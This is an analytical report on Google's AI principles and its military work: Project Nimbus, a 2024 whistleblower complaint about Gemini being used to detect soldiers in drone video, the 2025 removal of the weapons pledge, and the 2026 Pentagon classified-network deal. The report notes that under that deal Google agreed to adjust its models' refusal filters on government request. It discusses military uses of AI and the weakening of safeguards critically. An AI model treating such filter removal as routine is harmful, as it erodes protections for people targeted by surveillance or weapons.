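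The acceptable use policy may well have applied, but it was a poor substitute for the principles. It forbids customers to violate other people's legal rights, which could in theory cover a lot, but Google's staff seem to have understood it more narrowly. An internal report quoted in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* rated the risk of Israel breaking the policy "relatively low", because the government "should not be posting harmful content itself". The staff were apparently thinking of viruses and illegal images rather than military operations. The same report warned that if Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading most favourable to the customer would prevail.

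Google also expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service, and the contract did not let it restrict what the defence ministry or the security agency moved onto the cloud. Google was to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive government information they could not share with the rest of the company. This made the weapons pledge hard to apply, because Google could not judge the "implementation" of a general-purpose tool without knowing how the customer used it.

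Accounts differ on whether Google could have suspended Israel's access if it had discovered misuse. According to documents that The New York Times reviewed, Israel accepted Google's right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. A Guardian investigation in October 2025, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that Google and Amazon could not suspend Israel's access even if it broke their terms. The Guardian's account is probably more accurate because, according to The Wire, it had obtained a finalised version of the contract, while the Times relied on papers written for Google's executives. Soon after the contract was awarded, an Israeli finance ministry lawyer had also said that the tender did not allow the companies to end the service.

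In September 2025 Microsoft cut off a unit in Israel's defence ministry from some of its cloud services, after the Guardian reported that Israel was using them to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* cites the Guardian as reporting that the Nimbus contract would not let Google do the same.

At a staff meeting on 30 October 2024, an employee asked Walker how Google made sure that Nimbus was consistent with the AI Principles. Walker answered that Google had designed the contract for its public cloud, rather than for classified military information, and that everything on that cloud was subject to the acceptable use policy and terms of service. He did not explain how Google applied the principles themselves. Google told The New York Times that its process for reviewing government contracts included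 compliance with the principles, but it has not published the review of Nimbus. Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus is "not directed at" sensitive military work. That statement describes Google's intent, but the Israeli contract document lets the government "make any use of any service" in the catalogue.

### The protests of 2024

In April 2024, prompted by the war in Gaza, employees protested against Nimbus with sit-ins at two Google offices. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired around 50 workers for taking part in protests. In May nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They were a small part of the laboratory's staff, but its founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of its sale to Google. In October Google barred staff from displaying unauthorised signs or writing unauthorised messages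 on office whiteboards.

In 2018, management held long meetings about Maven and then gave up the contract, but it kept the Nimbus contract as protests continued. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, told Breese that a senior manager had refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and that the company deleted links she posted if they contained the word "genocide".

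### The complaint about July 2024

The most specific allegation that Google broke its weapons and surveillance pledges comes from a confidential complaint that a former employee filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the complaint, which concerns a technical support request that Google Cloud received in July 2024 from an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) email address. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint identifies as a military contractor.

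The sender was using Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, to find drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, but a bug sometimes made it miss them. Google's support staff offered suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the sender reported that the problem had resolved itself. The sender had copied in another Google employee, who the complaint alleges worked on the IDF's account.

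Google replied that it had answered "a general use question" with standard help-desk information, as it would for any customer. It also said the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The Post compared this with the price of Google's separate video-analysis service, which tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then for 15 cents a minute. At that rate, $200 would pay for about 39 hours of video a month, including the free minutes. Although Gemini's prices may have been different, the comparison suggests that the account's spending could cover testing but not the processing of a drone fleet's output.

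Google's answer relies on two of the four factors in the 2018 principles, the scale of the use and the difference between a general-purpose tool and custom work. On both, the case against Google is much weaker than it was for Maven, where its engineers adapted a product for the military over many months. But the weapons pledge has no exemption for small accounts. If the purpose was to find soldiers to attack, a low bill would not have made the use acceptable, and someone at Google should at least have asked what the video was for when the request came in.

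The documents show that Google's staff tried to help someone with a military email address detect soldiers from the air while the company was publicly distancing Nimbus from military work. They do not show what the work was for, or that Google's suggestions made Gemini any better at the task. The complaint links the work to Israel's operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence, and nothing the Post describes shows that anyone used the results in a strike or for surveillance. The Post had reported in January 2025 that Google employees hurried to give the Israeli military more access to AI after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that one warned that Israel might otherwise turn to Amazon.

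The former employee called Google's internal ethics review generally "robust" but accused the company of a double standard over Israel and Gaza. The narrower legal claim is that Google misled investors by breaking AI policies it had cited in federal filings. The SEC declined to comment to the Post. It does not publish such complaints and is not required to investigate them, and no outcome appears to have become public by December 2026.

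## The pledge removed and the military agreements that followed, 2025 to 2026

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 principles with a version that did not name any prohibited applications. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the change in the Google blog post *Responsible AI*, which also covered the company's yearly report on AI safety and responsibility.

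### The text of 4 February 2025

Three "core tenets" replaced the seven objectives. Under "bold innovation", Google promised AI that helps people, drives economic progress and enables scientific discovery. "Responsible development and deployment" means managing risks from design to use, and "collaborative progress, together" means building technology that others can put to good use. Google deleted all four exclusions, and the new text has no equivalent of the weapons and surveillance pledges. National security now appears between transportation and energy in a list of fields where organisations and governments use AI.

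Some of the 2018 wording survived, but it restricts Google less. The 2018 principles let Google weigh benefits against harms under the first exclusion, but not under the weapons pledge. Google now promises to assess in every case whether "the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks", so a weapon that seemed likely to save more lives than it took could pass this test. Robert Work had wanted the company to reason this way about Maven, and McGregor and Ng's objection to such weighing now applies to the whole text.

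Google's 2018 principles mentioned international law and human rights in a list of things the company would not do. The new version mentions them in describing the work Google will "focus on". The new wording is broader in one respect, because it says Google's work will "stay consistent with" accepted principles. That could arguably cover a lawful product with unlawful effects, while the 2018 exclusion considered only a technology's purpose. But international law permits most weapons, so the new wording does not replace the weapons pledge. Google also says it will still "take into account" whether a technology is a general-purpose tool or custom work.

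Hassabis and Manyika did not explain why Google removed the weapons pledge, and their post mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. Their general reasons for the update were that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published common frameworks for it. They also cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

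The spread of AI is a better reason for revising the objectives than for dropping the weapons pledge, because the word "principal" in the pledge already exempted most general-purpose technology. The common framework Google now uses for its yearly report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, doesn't cover what the pledge covered. It is a voluntary guide to managing risk and doesn't specify which weapons a company should refuse to build.

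The remaining argument, competition, is a serious one. Anyone who wants democracies to stay ahead has a reason to help their armed forces, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all loosened their own limits on military work in 2024. But the 2018 principles already let Google work with the Pentagon, and Hassabis and Manyika didn't give the further argument needed to justify extending that work to weapons.

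The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, objected the next day in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It called the new commitments imprecise and urged Google to honour the old ones, since armies were already using AI in airstrikes that harmed civilians. It also noted that the change came shortly after President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety.

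### From the 2025 contract to the drone contest

By then, Google had nearly removed the practical obstacle that kept it out of JEDI. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google Cloud announced on 28 May 2025 that two of its products had the Level 6 authorisation Google lacked in 2018, and that customers could use Gemini at that level and for top secret work.

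On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The office's chief, Doug Matty, expected uses in warfighting, intelligence and office systems.

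The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and to exchange information with the Pentagon in both directions. Building prototypes for one customer is closer to custom work than selling a finished service is, so by Google's own surviving test this contract deserved closer scrutiny than an ordinary cloud sale. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms had engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The stated purposes are broad enough to include such work, but they don't establish which prototypes Google built.

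Google's most widely used military product has been more mundane. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI portal for its own personnel that ran on Gemini. The portal had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. On 31 August xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the portal, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The 2018 principles would probably have allowed this kind of office work too.

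On 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest in which it had advanced. The contest was for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice, by converting a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions. Bloomberg found from records it reviewed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

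If Bloomberg is right, the withdrawal is the best evidence that Google's reviewers could still stop a military project a year after the company removed its weapons pledge. But it is weak evidence that Google has a rule against such work. Google didn't say publicly that the work conflicted with its principles, so it hasn't committed to refusing similar contests.

### The agreement for classified networks

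Anthropic, one of the other three companies with a 2025 contract, had meanwhile refused to remove contractual bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

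Google signed an amendment to its existing contract with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the amendment gave the Pentagon access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the Pentagon's software send requests directly to Google's models (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Pentagon could use the models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

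Neither side has published the full agreement. The first account, in The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), was that the deal contained none of the restrictions Anthropic had wanted. Later reports quoted a clause saying that Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, a category that includes choosing targets. The clause ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control", and the grammar leaves unclear whether that qualification covers only the weapons or the surveillance as well. If it covers both, the clause would permit mass surveillance of Americans with enough supervision. The reported clause does not define "appropriate".

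Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote on X that Google also "affirms it can't veto usage" and agrees that, when the government asks, it will change the safety filters that make its models refuse certain requests. Under those terms, Google has no obvious way to enforce the clause about surveillance and weapons.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites several experts who said the clause imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, read the terms to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI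 had published only a small part of its contract and that the rest might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

These readings depend on reported extracts, but they fit the wording. "Should not" gives advice, and "not intended for" states an intention. The firm limit is the word "lawful", which leaves Congress and the courts to decide what is allowed. Elected bodies arguably have a better claim than a supplier to make that decision, but American law permits much of what worries people. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI assemble it into detailed profiles, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

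Google would also struggle to find out about misuse. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February, describes how the company looks for misuse of its consumer products by examining logs, collecting user feedback and watching social media. None of these methods can work on a classified network cut off from the public internet, where Google cannot see what the Pentagon asks Gemini or how it uses the answers.

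### How the terms compare with the 2018 pledges

Google could have signed a version of this agreement in 2018. Gemini is a general-purpose tool whose principal purpose is clearly not to injure anyone. API access is also very different from the custom software of Maven. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too slow and large to run on a weapon such as a drone.

The reported clause discourages using Gemini for target selection only where human oversight is missing, so the Pentagon may use it to pick people to attack as long as somebody supervises. The weapons pledge had no exception for supervised use, so Google would have been agreeing in advance to a use that the pledge excluded. Google's duty to adjust safety settings makes the conflict worse. If a filter stopped Gemini from helping with a target list and Google changed the filter to allow it, Google could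 hardly describe itself as the distant supplier of a general tool.

A defender could fairly read "principal" as referring to what Gemini is mainly for, which a single use on a classified network would not change. Under that reading, the more widely Google sold a model, the less the pledge would restrict any one buyer.

The surveillance terms are harder to compare because Google never specified which "internationally accepted norms" it meant. But the 2018 pledge covered people everywhere, while the 2026 clause covers only domestic surveillance and doesn't protect foreigners abroad from the Pentagon. The pledge also relied on a standard outside American law, whereas the 2026 terms allow surveillance that violates international norms if it is legal in the United States.

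The drone contest is the simpler case because the weapons pledge, on almost any reading, would have covered software for commanding armed swarms. Google's decisions in 2026 thus matched the distinction between general-purpose tools and custom work, which the new principles kept, more closely than the distinction between weapons and everything else. The Next Web doubts that the first distinction means much on a classified network, where the Pentagon could use Gemini for the same tasks as the contest.

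### The letter and the defence

Hundreds of Google staff had tried to stop the deal before the company signed it, publishing a letter on the morning of 27 April that asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), said, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", and added that the systems make mistakes. The staff thought no narrower demand would work, since Google couldn't check how the Pentagon used its models on a classified network.

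Early counts ranged from 560 signatures to the more than 600 reported in Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). By early May, about a thousand people had signed. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. A third of the first group asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation.

Kent Walker replied the next day in an internal memo. According to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026), he wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" for many years, but he did not directly confirm that the contract existed. He also argued that staying engaged with governments on national security would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), which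 cites the Financial Times. The 2025 post had used the same reasoning. Walker was defending work with governments in general, while the staff had objected to work that Google could not oversee.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a post published on 15 July 2026, Turner wrote that Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That is defensible if Hassabis meant the wording since February 2025, or the surviving promise to weigh benefits against risks. But it is wrong about the 2018 version, because Hassabis himself had announced the end of its four exclusions.

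### Why the protest had less effect

In 2018 about 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations were enough to end the Maven contract. A DeepMind researcher quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that staff never had much direct power, but they could make a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. By 2026 staff found this harder to do, and Google had more to lose by refusing military work.

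Layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had made workers more anxious about their jobs. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had learnt from that dispute and shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network, where the 2018 campaign began. Google also never clearly told staff that it was negotiating with the Pentagon, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said many didn't know about the deal. Workers could still organise large petitions. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reports that more than 4,500 Google workers signed one in July 2026, but it was about job security.

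On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with Google and several of its competitors, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) counts seven companies, and EconoTimes eight. Because these competitors had also made agreements, an employee who disliked the work had fewer other places to go, and the Pentagon would have lost little if Google had refused.

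The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably mattered most. Google lost a contract worth about $15 million and faced some angry speeches when it gave up Maven. A company that refused in 2026 risked a designation that would force every defence contractor to drop its products. For a cloud business, that could cost far more than the contract, which was capped at $200 million. No public document shows that this threat decided the matter for Google, but its executives had watched the Pentagon carry it out two months earlier against Anthropic, a competitor in which Google was investing up to $40 billion, according to The Next Web.

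### Resignations and the union

Some people left anyway. A Google director resigned in June and is quoted in the headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Turner announced his departure in July. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, had told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was insufficient for military and classified work. Google responded that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and acceptable use policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns.

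Sofia Liguori, the engineer who had tried to discuss Nimbus with her team, left on 20 October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working and took sick leave and holiday. She wrote in her farewell letter that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

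In May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) who had stayed at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite. Google pointed out that only existing union members had voted. The members wanted Google to restore the 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service.

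John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google maintained that it had acted in good faith and listened to both opponents and supporters of the union. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 people would be eligible for representation. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the number at 1,200 on 1 December and expected a vote soon.

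Even a clear win for the unions might not reopen the Pentagon agreement. Google described their request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Once the committee has ordered recognition, British law obliges an employer to negotiate only on those subjects, so the unions would have to persuade Google to discuss weapons as well.
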